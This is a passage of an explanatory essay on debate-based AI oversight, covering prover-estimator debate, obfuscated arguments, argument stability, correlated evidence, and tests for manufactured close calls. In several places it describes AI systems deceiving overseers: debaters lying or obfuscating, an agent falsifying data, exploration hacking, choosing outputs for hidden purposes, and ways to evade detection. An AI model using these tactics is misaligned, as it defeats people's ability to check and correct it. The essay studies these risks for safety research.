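It is also unclear which questions the 1 per cent refers to. A judge may make few mistakes on the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters keep raising strange ones. If most of these fall within the 1 per cent that the judge gets wrong, the assumption is true but gives no protection. Measuring the error rate on the questions debaters raise would avoid this, but the organisers would still have to assume that the judge is usually right about them.

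A commenter under the post saw the opposite danger. If the answers that bear on one dispute make up a tiny share of all questions, Bob could overrule every one of them and defeat a sound argument. There is also no obvious way to choose the percentage he may overrule, since for many of these questions nobody has correct answers to compare with the judge's. One reply suggested raising the percentage until it starts to interfere with useful work, then lowering it slightly. The percentage would then depend on how much work the organisers are willing to lose, regardless of the judge's true error rate.

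## True arguments that the same rules reject

Soundness limits a lying prover's reward, but it would hold even if an honest prover received nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also prove completeness, which guarantees an honest Alice a minimum reward. In the July 2026 version of their paper, her average reward is at least 1/rho^(d+1), whatever Bob's strategy and computing power. She receives exactly this amount if Bob is honest, so he gains nothing by lying.

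The guarantee covers a question only if two conditions hold. First, Alice must be able to give the right answer to the question and every subclaim in her argument, including those the debate never reaches. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this provability. Second, each split in her argument must be stable enough for the organisers' chosen value of rho. If each condition fails for at most 1 per cent of questions, the guarantee covers at least 98 per cent of them.

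### Knowing the answer but not the parts

An honest Alice can be certain of her answer and still fail the first condition. Suppose ten coins together weigh one gram too little, so both debaters know that exactly one is fake. Asked whether the ten include a fake, Alice truthfully answers yes and makes ten subclaims, each that a particular coin is fake. The organisers have set rho at 2 and allow one split, so an honest Bob would leave her with 1/2², or 0.25.

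Bob lies by saying there is no chance that the ten coins include a fake, and later that there is no chance that any particular coin is fake. His figures agree with each other, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit. She has to pick a coin at random for the laboratory and declare Bob's estimate too low. One time in ten she picks the fake and gains a point. Otherwise she gains nothing, so she averages 0.10, and the lie has saved Bob 0.15.

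This argument has a rho of 1, the best possible score, because the conclusion rests entirely on the one fake coin. Alice loses out only because she doesn't know which coin is fake. She could avoid the problem by offering the joint weighing as her argument, since she can answer every question about it.

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving explained why the theory needs provability. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem as a polynomial and ask for the polynomial's value at a huge number of points. This always yields plenty of evidence, which a debater could turn into a stable argument. But Irving called such constructions "silly things", and the argument is useless if nobody can work out the values.

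The condition excludes some real expertise. In its safety case sketch, UK AISI warns that people may know some truths only from having seen many examples. It gives research taste as a case that may be hard to defend by deduction. An experienced researcher may correctly judge that an experiment will fail, but be unable to answer the smaller questions someone else would break that judgement into.

### Why lying doesn't pay when both conditions hold

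Alice's strategy in the proof is to call every estimate too low if the claim is true and too high if it is false, and to always pursue the subclaim Bob is most wrong about.

Write r for 1/rho, e_d for the error in Bob's opening estimate, and e_(k−1) for his largest error about a subclaim in round k. Compared with honesty, lying changes Bob's reward as follows:

- At the opening, he gains r^(d+1) × e_d.
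- In round k, he gains at most r^k × (rho × e_(k−1) − e_k), which equals r^(k−1) × e_(k−1) − r^k × e_k.
- At the judge's check, he loses e_0.

The second line depends on the split being stable. Bob incurs a penalty for his earlier error, e_k, unless his new probabilities reproduce it. Stability limits the error they can reproduce to rho times his largest new error.

With two splits, the total is

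r³e₂ + (re₁ − r²e₂) + (e₀ − re₁) − e₀ = (r³ − r²)e₂.

The later errors cancel for any number of splits, leaving (r^(d+1) − r^d) × e_d. This is negative whenever rho is above 1 and Bob's opening estimate is wrong. He can postpone the penalty for an error by making another one further down, but the penalty at the next stage is then at least as large as the amount he avoided.

The printed proof contains two slips in this sum. It adds the loss at the judge's check instead of subtracting it, and it labels that error one level too low, so the terms don't cancel. The corrected sum gives the result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues state.

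### Ten true steps

The second condition fails when an argument is more delicate than the organisers allowed for. Suppose a conclusion needs ten steps, all true, and Alice can answer every question about them. The argument has a rho of 10, but the organisers have set rho at 2 and allow one split.

Alice says the conclusion is true, and Bob gives it no chance. After she lists the steps, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination the organisers can draw from his probabilities contains a false step, so the draw is consistent with his opening estimate. Alice gets nothing at the opening or for an inconsistency.

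Bob has given each step a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks any step and says his estimate is too low, the judge confirms the step, and she receives 0.10. If Bob had been honest, she would have received 0.25. He therefore does better by denying a true conclusion outright, while being wrong by only 10 percentage points about each step.

If the organisers set rho at 10, the same lie still leaves Alice with 0.10, but an honest Bob would now have left her with only 0.01, so lying makes his loss ten times as large.

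This lie no longer benefits Bob once rho is above about 3.2, because 1/rho² is then below 0.10. But he can tell another lie by opening honestly, with a probability of 100 per cent, and only afterwards saying that exactly one step is false. If Alice follows the strategy in the proof, she has declared his opening estimate too low, and she loses when the draw contradicts the conclusion. The table shows her average reward in each case.

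| Rho set by the organisers | Bob is honest | Bob denies the conclusion from the start | Bob accepts the conclusion, then says one step is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Alice could protect herself by calling an estimate of 100 per cent "about right", but Bob could then open at 99 per cent. Her strategy guarantees the full honest reward only when rho reaches 10.

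Even with rho at 2, Alice still gets a reward of 0.10 for the honest answer when Bob denies the conclusion from the start. But the organisers can't tell from this reward that she was honest, because by the soundness theorem, a prover who is right about only 40 per cent of questions could also average 0.10.

If Bob keeps telling this lie, Alice can do better by lying too. She answers that the conclusion is false and gains 0.25 at the opening, because Bob agrees with her. She then picks a true step, says his 90 per cent is too low and gains another 0.10. Bob's best reply to a prover who denies the conclusion is to tell the truth, which leaves her with nothing. Her lie therefore works only until he adapts, which is another reason to update Bob more often than Alice in training.

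The organisers can allow more splits instead of raising rho, as with the chain of eight steps. Four halvings with rho at 2 are enough for the ten steps, and they leave an honest Alice with 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. That is three times what she would get by listing all ten steps with rho at 10.

### Whether this leaves the original problem unsolved

Barnes praised the technical work in her first comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She had always seen them as a completeness problem, where the hard part is accepting long honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the post that first described the problem.

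She was talking about the 2025 definition of stability when she said that a proof "is out" if it needs every step to be correct. Under the July 2026 definition, Alice can defend such a proof by repeated halving.

Her wider complaint still holds in another form, because the protocol requires more work as the proof gets longer. If a proof has T necessary steps and T is a power of two, repeatedly halving it down to single steps earns an honest Alice 1/(2T), which is 1/2,048 for 1,024 steps. The theoretical limit on Bob's size then contains a factor of 2,048², or about 4 million, while writing out the whole proof would take 1,024 steps. The protocol accepts the proof, but by this measure checking every line would take less work.

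The limit on Bob's size may be much too pessimistic, but Li and colleagues' minimum also applies here. For a proof of this kind, a checker who is right 95 per cent of the time needs at least about 920 human judgements, unless the checker can use knowledge of how people reach them. A protocol that doesn't use this knowledge therefore helps little with long proofs.

Barnes's second hope for debate concerns the knowledge that often lets people who understand a subject tell quickly which part of an argument would contain a flaw if there were one. In her example of testing for primes, mathematicians have concepts that let them decide fairly quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they have no such shortcut for finding the interval that contains a factor of an enormous number. A protocol that could distinguish these two situations could accept some long, delicate arguments and reject the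 obfuscated ones, but nobody in the exchange claimed to have one.

Barnes's first hope is that the problem seldom arises. It may be difficult to build an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary false claim, or most things that debaters know may have a short and stable argument. She thinks exceptions to the second possibility are easy to find, and mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A system that has learned a language from a lot of untranslated text may know what a sentence means but have no short argument to show it. But she allows that such cases may be rare. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

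Irving replied "I agree with this!", so the two sides agree more than the talk of proofs being "out" suggests. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written in the post that their paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The two sides disagree more about how much it matters that a protocol can be sound without solving that problem. Pfau thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments but hadn't realised that the difficulty lay only in completeness.

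In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to two ways around the difficulty. The first is that an honest prover needs only one stable decomposition of the question, and in this protocol she writes the subclaims herself.

The museum that can't prove all 14 sales of its painting could use this. Suppose it has five true lines of evidence (pigments, brushwork, canvas, signature and an early inventory), and any three would establish who painted the picture. That argument has a rho of 5/3. With one split and a rho chosen to match, the honest reward is 0.36, compared with about 0.005 for the chain of 14 sales. But this helps only if the five lines exist, because rewording can't make the attribution sturdy if the museum has only the sales records.

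The second is to have a program such as Lean check formal proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a thousand steps can be replaced by two subclaims, that Lean accepts the proof and that the formal statement matches the original question. Both have to hold, so rho is 2. This helps with mathematics and some software, but nobody can yet put an argument about floating icebergs or a research plan into Lean without first making many disputable assumptions.

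Brown-Cohen and colleagues also defend stability as a reasonable requirement for evidence. Researchers who combine the results of many studies routinely drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, and they distrust a conclusion that depends on one of them. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues want Alice to supply enough tests that her code probably works even if Bob doubts any single test. These examples suit uncertain evidence better than proofs, since a proof is no less trustworthy because it would fail without one of its steps.

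Pfau suggested a way to test how often honest people can find a stable argument. Two debaters read a mathematical proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the logic doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like here.

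### Buying stability with independent evidence

The 2025 version of the paper included a theorem, left out of the July 2026 text, that gave a general method for constructing stable arguments. The method replaces each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving trace it to John von Neumann, who in the 1950s studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

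Suppose an argument depends on whether a bridge cable is sound. Alice offers nine pieces of evidence instead of one inspection, and each piece has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, at least five of the nine will be wrong only about 0.09 per cent of the time. An error of 10 percentage points in each piece becomes an error of less than 0.1 percentage points in the verdict, which is well within the 2025 definition.

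The theorem requires enough supporting evidence for every judgement the argument relies on, and each piece must be very likely to be right whatever the other pieces show. Evidence that is right only two thirds of the time would also work, but Alice would need more of it. The required number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of splits, so the method is hard to apply to deep arguments even when independent evidence exists.

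Voting can't offer the same protection under the July 2026 definition, which limits each error separately and lets errors coincide. A single true subclaim has a rho of 1. A majority vote over three true subclaims has a rho of 1.5, a vote over nine has 1.8, and rho approaches 2 as the number of subclaims grows. By this measure, the vote makes the argument slightly more delicate. It still protects against scattered mistakes, but no amount of evidence rules out mistakes that occur together.

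The example of the nine pieces of evidence about the cable shows how much depends on this. In every row of the table, each piece has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

| How the pieces go wrong | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.09% |
| All nine together, 10% of the time | 10% |
| A random five together, 18% of the time | 18% |

### When the evidence shares an error

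*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post that no specialist had checked when it appeared, examines the second row of the table. Its author imagines a blind spot, such as one faulty source behind all the evidence. A judge who checks the pieces one at a time finds the error rate he expected. But more evidence doesn't help, as with the engineers who shared a faulty instrument, and a majority of a million pieces would still be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

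Complete dependence like this is fairly easy to notice once somebody compares two pieces, because they always fail together. The post also considers much weaker connections, and its result is simple to derive. Suppose there are s pieces of evidence, each wrong with probability p, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. (A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always coincide.) The variance of the share of wrong pieces, which measures how much that share fluctuates from one question to the next, is

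p(1 − p) × (1 + (s − 1)c) / s.

If the errors of m pieces were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = s / (1 + (s − 1)c).

So s connected pieces are worth m independent ones. As s grows, m approaches 1/c but never exceeds it. If the correlation c is 0.01, the limit is 100, and 100 connected pieces are worth about 50 independent ones, 1,000 about 91, and 10,000 about 99.

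A hundred independent votes might sound like plenty. If each were wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance that half or more were wrong would be less than one in 10²³. But the equivalence applies only to how much the share of wrong pieces fluctuates, and the chance of a wrong majority can be far larger. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result that the post also uses, it can be as high as

V / (V + (½ − p)²),

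where V is the variance. With unlimited evidence, p at 10 per cent and c at 0.01, V is 0.0009 and the limit is about 0.56 per cent. This happens if a shared fault makes half the evidence wrong on about one question in 180 and the error rate is slightly below 10 per cent on all the others. For that one question in 180, collecting more evidence is useless.

The post is not quite right that a complete blind spot is the worst case for whatever correlation exists. When p is 10 per cent, evidence can reach Cantelli's limit only if the correlation is at most about 0.44. The last row of the table above shows that errors affecting a bare majority of the pieces do more damage than errors affecting all of them, because they can happen more often without changing the error rate of any single piece.

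A correlation of 0.01 is hard to detect. Two independent pieces would both be wrong 1 per cent of the time, and two with this correlation 1.09 per cent. An auditor comparing one pair at a time would need roughly 50,000 pairs with known answers before the difference was twice the usual sampling error. The post suggests estimating correlations from many past debates with the same prover and refusing to rely on a vote when the worst case is too bad. Its author notes that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first.

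None of this affects the proof of soundness, which assumes neither stability nor independence. If Bob knows that all nine pieces about the cable come from one instrument, he can assign a 10 per cent chance to all nine being wrong together. The problem in the 2025 theory is with completeness. An honest Alice relied on independence to make her argument stable, and without it the theorem no longer guarantees her a reward. The July 2026 completeness result already allows for errors that coincide, so it doesn't need independence, but it guarantees her less.

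Voting can still lead to a false answer by changing the question, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned in the 2025 version. Suppose all 60 studies of a drug used the same faulty monitor and found a fall in blood pressure that didn't happen. The organisers want to know whether the drug works, but the debate settles only whether most of the studies support it. Alice earns her reward by truthfully saying that they do. Soundness holds for the question she debated, but the organisers still approve a drug that doesn't work.

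Anyone who relies on a vote for safety has to know that the evidence is independent, and the protocol can't establish that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this requires either other knowledge of how the evidence came about or a further debate about its origin. That debate would need its own evidence, which might have the same fault.

### Questions that get no answer

UK AISI's safety case sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person one to three weeks. The intended training method is prover-estimator debate. The sketch treats instability as a loss of usefulness rather than a danger, because the protocol "will simply return no answer" to an unstable question. It adds that the method would not be very useful if this happened to a large share of the questions that matter.

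The sketch claims that small changes in the probabilities would not change the outcome of the full argument that debate is meant to shorten. It leaves the box for supporting evidence empty, because the researchers were not yet sure how to support the claim. They list relaxing this stability requirement as an open problem, and suggest either turning unstable arguments into stable ones or asking debaters only to be honest, even if they can't always reach the correct answer.

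The rules of prover-estimator debate don't let Alice, the prover, decline to answer. She has to say yes or no at the start, and she receives a score at the end. An honest prover with a delicate argument gets a low score, but one debate can't show whether the cause was delicacy, a lie or chance. The organisers would have to add a rule that lets Alice decline a question, or decide which answers to ignore. The first option raises the old problem of pleading ignorance, since a prover who can always decline never has to answer a difficult question.

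Whether it is safe for a debate to end without an answer depends on what people do next. In UK AISI's plan, the company puts the agent's finished paper through several debates and uses it only if it passes every one. If a debate gives no answer, the company doesn't use the paper, so a false result does no harm, but the company also loses true results. If a sound paper had a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent debates, it would pass all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

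Suppose instead that the question is whether the agent has been falsifying its data, and that the company will keep using the agent unless someone shows that it has. Silence then favours the agent, just as an unsettled crux favours the side without the burden of proof.

A prover who wants to keep the right answer from being accepted can give that answer but support it with a needlessly fragile argument, such as a list of 14 sales when she could have mentioned the pigments. This earns her a lower reward, so training should discourage it wherever she could have found a sturdier argument. But it would not discourage a system that deliberately passes up rewards so that training won't reinforce certain behaviour. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and describes the lack of reliable safeguards against it as a major gap in the plan.

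One side of a question can also be more delicate than the other. If all ten parts of a program work, the claim that it has no faults has a rho of 10. If exactly one part is broken, the claim that it has a fault has a rho of 1, and a prover who knows which part is broken can defend her claim with a single check. A company that installs software only after a debate clears it will therefore reject some good software. But the same imbalance works against an agent that has planted a fault, provided the prover can find it.

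## Tests for a manufactured close call

When a debate comes down to a question nobody can settle, the judge wants to know whether the evidence was always that close or a debater arranged it. Researchers have proposed two relevant checks for debate. One tests how sensitive an argument is, and the other tests whether a debater can solve similar problems. Other tests could be adapted from AI training, medicine and economics, but how well they would work in a debate is a guess.

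### Checking how easily the verdict flips

The simplest test is to vary the judge's confidence in each part of an argument slightly and see whether the verdict changes. A judge who is 95 per cent sure of each of the painting's 14 sales can redo the calculation at 90 per cent and at 100. If the records are independent, his confidence in the whole chain ranges from 23 to 100 per cent, so he shouldn't rest a verdict on it. If the museum argues instead that any three of five independent lines of evidence would settle who painted the picture, the same changes leave his confidence between 99.1 and 100 per cent.

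Medical researchers often test a result by dropping each study in turn, but this can miss a very close count. If 31 of 60 studies favour a drug, dropping a favourable one leaves 30 of 59, which is still a majority. If the judge counts that study as unfavourable, the drug has only 30 of 60 and loses its majority. Dropping studies one at a time also misses errors that several studies share, so a careful checker would drop all the studies from one laboratory together as well.

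Li and colleagues build the check into their protocol. Alice has to answer every subclaim, and she loses at once if her answers don't imply her main claim. Bob then calculates rho for her answers. If it is above a limit the organisers set beforehand, she loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues there until a person can check what is left. Bob only has to understand how the subclaims fit together, not which of them are false.

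If Alice's main claim is false, each round has at least a 1/rho chance of landing on another false claim, where rho is the limit. With a limit of 4 and two rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of catching her, and 47 independent debates have at least a 95 per cent chance of catching her at least once. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and stays under the limit wins all 47.

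Since Bob uses only the claimed answers, Alice can disguise a close count by misreporting it, but the more studies she misreports, the more likely Bob is to find a lie. Suppose 31 of 60 studies are favourable under a cutoff of five points, and Alice wants to show that most are not. If she lies about one study and claims 30, rho is 30 and she fails. To get rho under a limit of 4, she has to claim 21 or fewer, so she must misreport at least ten studies. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of picking one of them.

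The dishonest debater can more easily put the close call inside a subclaim, which the calculation doesn't cover. The landlord's question about midnight gets the best possible score.

How often the check would accuse an honest debater depends on how delicate honest arguments usually are. If every true majority from 31 to 60 were equally common, a limit of 4 would reject nine of the 30, and a limit of 11 would reject two. A limit of 4 would also reject any list of five or more necessary steps, even a sound one. A true majority of 22 out of 42 gets the same score whether a debater excluded the other 18 studies or nobody ran them.

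### Offering a better way to split the question

The judge has to know what else Alice could have argued to tell those two cases apart. One way to find out is to let Bob split the same question another way, with a wider margin. If his version survives its own debate, the judge treats Alice's close call as manufactured. Bob could answer the count of 31 studies with the count of 40 under the three-point cutoff. The tenant's defender could answer the midnight question by pointing to 35 early payments. If Bob finds no wider margin, the question may be close under every framing, like the one about the two evenly matched runners.

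*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) proposed a game that puts a similar burden on the accuser, though it addresses a different problem. An AI system often has many correct answers to choose from, and a misaligned system could choose those that serve a hidden purpose. For example, it might give research advice that is sound in every detail but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. In the game, Bob secretly chooses a description of bad outputs, and then Alice produces an output. Alice wins if her output doesn't match the description. If it does match, Bob wins only if he can produce another output that scores about as well and doesn't match.

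Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar score. The rival-split test works only if the same is true of arguments and Bob can find the better argument. A dishonest debater can defeat the test by choosing questions on which Bob doesn't know the other evidence. For example, the landlord would do well against an opponent who had never seen the tenant's payment record.

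One commenter thought the game would make a well-behaved Alice worse. If Bob chose a description that matches good outputs, she would have to produce bad ones about half the time to stay unpredictable. Someone replied that nearly all high-scoring outputs are probably harmless, so an Alice who varied her choices widely would still seldom do harm. A debate could avoid this problem by specifying in advance that the suspicious feature is a narrow margin, so that Bob has nothing to choose in secret.

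The judge still has to decide whether the two splits answer the same question. Alice will say that the count of 40 doesn't, because patients gain nothing from a fall of less than five points, and she may be right. The dispute then moves from the close study to the choice of cutoff. That helps if the judge can tell which cutoff is reasonable. He probably can in the tenant's case, but he may know too little medicine to do so in the drug case.

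A dishonest debater can also use this test against an honest one. The two runners have won five races each, and the honest debater says they are too close to call. Her opponent looks for a group of four races, such as those in the rain, that were all won by the same runner. A randomly chosen group of four has a one in 21 chance of this. If he tries 20 unrelated ways of choosing four races, he has about a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one such group, which he can present as the wider split she should have used.

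Some researchers guard against this kind of selection with multiverse analysis, in which they repeat an analysis under every reasonable set of choices and report all the results. In a debate, both sides could similarly list the splits they consider reasonable before anyone works out the margins. If only one split on the list is close and the debater insisted on that one, she should have to explain why.

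### Setting the debater a similar problem

Before they developed prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested another way to expose a debater who claims to know things she doesn't. Their post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies it to the factoring example, where Alice says none of her intervals contains a factor of x. Bob multiplies two large primes of his own, then puts the same questions about his number to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. Because he knows the factors, he can refute any false answer.

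In the formal version, the debaters share a source of answers, D, which gives yes, no or "I don't know" for any question. (Computer scientists call such a source an oracle.) Human judgement is a second source that knows less. Alice obfuscates by writing yes or no where D gives "I don't know". Each round of the debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice writes out her argument, with an answer to every subproblem.
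2. Bob either names a step that he thinks is wrong or invents a similar problem to which he secretly has the solution.
3. If he invents a problem, a fresh copy of Alice tries to answer it. If the copy says yes or no, Bob may continue the debate on his own problem. If it says "I don't know", he has to choose a step from the original argument after all.

This works only if Bob can make up problems that he can answer but D can't, and if Alice can't tell them from those that come up in real debates.

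Brown-Cohen and Irving show that the first condition can fail. Their example uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length and is practically impossible to run backwards. Suppose the problem is to find a w that, combined with a given x, hashes to all zeros. Bob can't make up a solved example, because finding such a w is as hard for him as for anyone else. He needs some freedom in how he sets the problem. If the target can be any string, he can choose x and w first and use their hash as the target.

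They also considered requiring that every type of question come up about as often as its opposite. Bob could then invent a puzzle and a possible solution, check whether the solution works, and ask whichever question it answers. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. A computer can quickly tell whether a large network has a route between two points shorter than a given length, but nobody knows a fast general method for telling whether it has one longer than a given length that never visits the same point twice. The requirement would therefore call for questions that no practical debater can answer.

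A commenter pointed out that Alice could escape more simply by having the fresh copy say "I don't know". The copy can tell that it doesn't know the factors of Bob's number, and under the rules its admission sends Bob back to guessing. One of the two researchers replied that repeated admissions could count as evidence against Alice only if someone could show that the similar problems were about as hard as the original. He added that they didn't know how to express this usefully.

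The challenge catches a debater who uses a knife-edge crux only if she overstates what she knows. Bob could collect old rent payments, hide the payment times and ask a copy of the landlord which ones were late. A copy that claimed to be certain would soon make a mistake. But the landlord can avoid being caught this way by admitting that he doesn't know when the tenant paid.

Under the current rules, an honest debater loses nothing by saying "I don't know". If the organisers counted that answer against her, they would penalise people who know about only one case for a special reason, such as a witness who saw the bank's record of this payment but of no other. Bob could also test copies of her in private on similar problems until one made a mistake. If she is wrong about one such problem in 20, he needs 20 attempts on average. The problem he found this way would no longer be typical of real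 debates, but somebody would have to notice that it wasn't.

Another test comes from the discussion under the post. For many tasks, a debater offers the best answer she has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. The organisers could run the debate twice, giving a different side extra time in each run, and see whether the result changes. If it does, the question was open only because a debater had stopped looking for a better answer. This test would work for the vote on the tram line, but not for the tenant's payment or the factoring example.

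### Changing the question

The organisers can also make a close call less useful to a dishonest debater by changing the question. They can ask how much a drug lowers blood pressure and require an interval, such as 3.8 to 4.2 points, instead of asking whether the drug lowers it by at least five points. A standard scoring rule for 95 per cent intervals penalises a debater by the width of her interval plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. She does best on average by giving the interval she believes in. The rule works only if somebody eventually learns the true value, and whoever has to approve the drug still needs a yes or a no.

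If the verdict has to be yes or no, the organisers can fix the cutoff before the debate so that a debater can't move it towards the evidence. Researchers do the same when they register the main outcome of a clinical trial before collecting the data. Some questions will still be close by accident. If the true effects of many drugs are spread evenly over a ten-point range and each estimate is accurate to within 0.2 points, about 4 per cent of the drugs will fall too near the cutoff to call.

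But a cutoff fixed in advance would not stop the landlord, because the midnight rent deadline was set long before the dispute began. He chose to make the tenant's reliability depend on meeting that deadline, and no organiser could list beforehand every fact that a debater might declare decisive.

A verdict of "too close to call", which Irving and colleagues already allowed in the form of a plea of ignorance, creates new thresholds. If the verdict covers every estimate from 4.8 to 5.2 points, the debaters can argue about whether the estimate is 4.79 or 4.81. This argument matters less if the verdict gives each side half a win. But a debater who would otherwise lose nine times in ten still gains from the verdict, because half a win is as good as a coin flip. To remove that gain, the organisers would have to award less than a tenth of a win for the verdict, and an honest debater who truthfully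 said that the runners were evenly matched would also get less than that.

The organisers could instead draw the cutoff at random once the arguments are finished. Suppose the debaters know only that it will be somewhere between 0 and 10 points. They argue about the size of the effect and arrive at 4 points, give or take 0.2. The draw then leaves the case unresolved only if it lands between 3.8 and 4.2, which happens 0.4/10, or 4 per cent, of the time. In general, if an estimate is good to within u and the cutoff comes from a band of width W that extends well beyond the estimate on both sides, the unresolved share is

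2u / W.

A debater who can't choose the cutoff can still try to increase u, the share of draws left unresolved. If she persuades the judge that the estimate is accurate only to within a whole point, 20 per cent of draws are unresolved. She can also argue for a narrower band. A one-point band centred on the estimate would leave 40 per cent unresolved. Using the draw doesn't require accusing anyone, so an honest debater's only risk is the same chance of an unresolved draw.

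The drawback is that a random cutoff changes the question. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 4 points would pass about 40 per cent of draws, regardless of how large an effect patients need. A doctor who wants to know whether it reaches 5 points learns little from a ruling that it reaches 2.7. If the true effect is almost exactly 5 points, her question is as hard to call as it was before. Random cutoffs therefore suit training better, where the organisers want to reward accurate arguments about effect size over thousands of debates and don't have to act on any single verdict.

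### Looking for patterns across many debates

A debater who habitually manufactures close calls may leave a pattern, even if nobody can tell whether any one crux was manufactured. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied biases that are too small to prove one at a time. They used the version of doubly-efficient debate that tolerates small errors in the probabilities given by one debater, Alice, so she can shift all her figures slightly in one direction. They prove that she still wins about as often if the shifts are small enough, while the shifts gradually reveal information about some other matter. In their example, a debater truthfully shows that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence hinting that somebody neglected its maintenance.

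As a remedy, they let Bob challenge her average error over the last N steps. The tolerance for the average is the single-step tolerance divided by √N, so over 100 steps it is a tenth as large. They prove that under this rule a debater with a true claim and no added bias wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one with a large enough steady bias wins at most one time in 150. The drawback is that the judge has to check many more steps.

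This check tests for drift within a single debate, not for close cruxes, but the organisers could apply the same reasoning across debates. For every numerical crux, they would record how far the best estimate was from the threshold and which side it favoured.

In 2008, the economist Justin McCrary published a test for a related kind of manipulation. If students need 50 marks for a scholarship and can influence the marking, more of them will score 50 or 51 than 48 or 49. His test compares how many scores fall just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose a prover has had 40 cruxes within one percentage point of a threshold. If she hasn't interfered, about 20 should be on each side. A split of at least 30 to 10 in her favour would happen by chance about once in 900 such records.

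Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced p-curve analysis in 2014 to detect researchers who keep reanalysing their data until the result counts as statistically significant, which usually means a p-value below 0.05. When an effect is real, very low p-values are more common than values just under 0.05. If researchers stop as soon as they pass the threshold, the values cluster just below it. A debater who moves a cutoff only as far as she needs to would likewise win many cruxes narrowly.

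These methods detect people who want to be on one particular side of a threshold. A debater who wants a question too close to call doesn't mind which side it falls on, so her cruxes would cluster on both sides. McCrary's test could miss this cluster because the number of cruxes would not jump at the threshold. The organisers would have to compare the number of cruxes near the threshold with the number slightly further away, as economists do with incomes near the edge of a tax bracket. If bands one point wide usually contain 20 cruxes each, and the two bands next to the threshold contain 60 in total instead of 40, the excess is about three standard deviations.

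Honest debaters would also produce a hump of cases near the cutoff. The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that lawsuits that go to trial are unusually close, because the parties settle when the outcome is obvious. Similarly, organisers send the hard questions to debate, and debaters concede points they would clearly lose. Rounding adds to the hump, because researchers report falls of 5.0 points more often than they measure exactly 5, and people who choose cutoffs also tend to pick round numbers.

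A comparison between debaters is fair only if they have faced equally hard questions. The organisers could assign questions to different systems at random, or have one system defend the right answer in half of its debates and the wrong answer in the rest. If that system's debates come down to a close crux 30 per cent of the time when it defends the wrong answer and 10 per cent of the time when it defends the right one, the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain the difference. But this only works with questions whose answers the organisers already know, and the system may behave differently on questions they can't check.

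A dishonest debater can escape notice by manufacturing close calls sparingly, since five extra knife-edge cruxes among 40 are within normal variation. She can also aim for questions that are hard to settle but not right at the threshold. An honest debater may be accused through bad luck. If the organisers test 20 honest debaters and accuse any whose record would occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time, they will accuse one on average. An accusation based on a debater's whole record also doesn't show which debates reached the wrong verdict.

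### Detecting close calls or penalising all of them

A flat penalty, such as the limit in Li and colleagues' protocol, applies to any delicate argument Alice makes, whatever made it delicate. To apply this penalty, the judge needs only Alice's answers, the rule that combines them, and a limit chosen in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the equivalent feature of prover-estimator debate by arguing that their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, so it has to reject both.

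Detecting a manufactured close call takes knowledge of the subject that a judge who needs a debate is likely to lack. To compare rival splits, he has to recognise when two of them answer the same question. To use the similar-problem challenge, he has to know that the problems are equally hard. To interpret a cluster of close cruxes, he has to know how often honest debaters arrive at close cruxes too.

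A judge who can test for manufactured cruxes can spare many honest debaters. Suppose 100 debates end on a close crux, and dishonest debaters manufactured ten of them. A flat penalty would fall on 100 debaters, 90 of them honest. A test that catches eight in ten manufactured cruxes and wrongly flags one in ten of the rest would flag eight dishonest debaters and nine honest ones. Just over half of those flagged would still be honest, but the number of honest debaters penalized would fall from 90 to nine.

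The 90 overstates the harm of a flat penalty, however, because an honest debater can avoid the penalty by finding, before the debate starts, an argument that doesn't depend on a close call. She knows her own evidence, so she can often find one more easily than an opponent who has to come up with a rival split on the spot. The penalty then falls mainly on honest debaters who have no such argument.

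## What experiments with people and language models have shown

Penalizing close calls also hurts honest debaters, so the penalty is justified only if dishonest debaters deliberately create close calls. Experiments are needed to test whether they do, and the earliest relevant ones used people in place of AI systems.

### Physics debates between people

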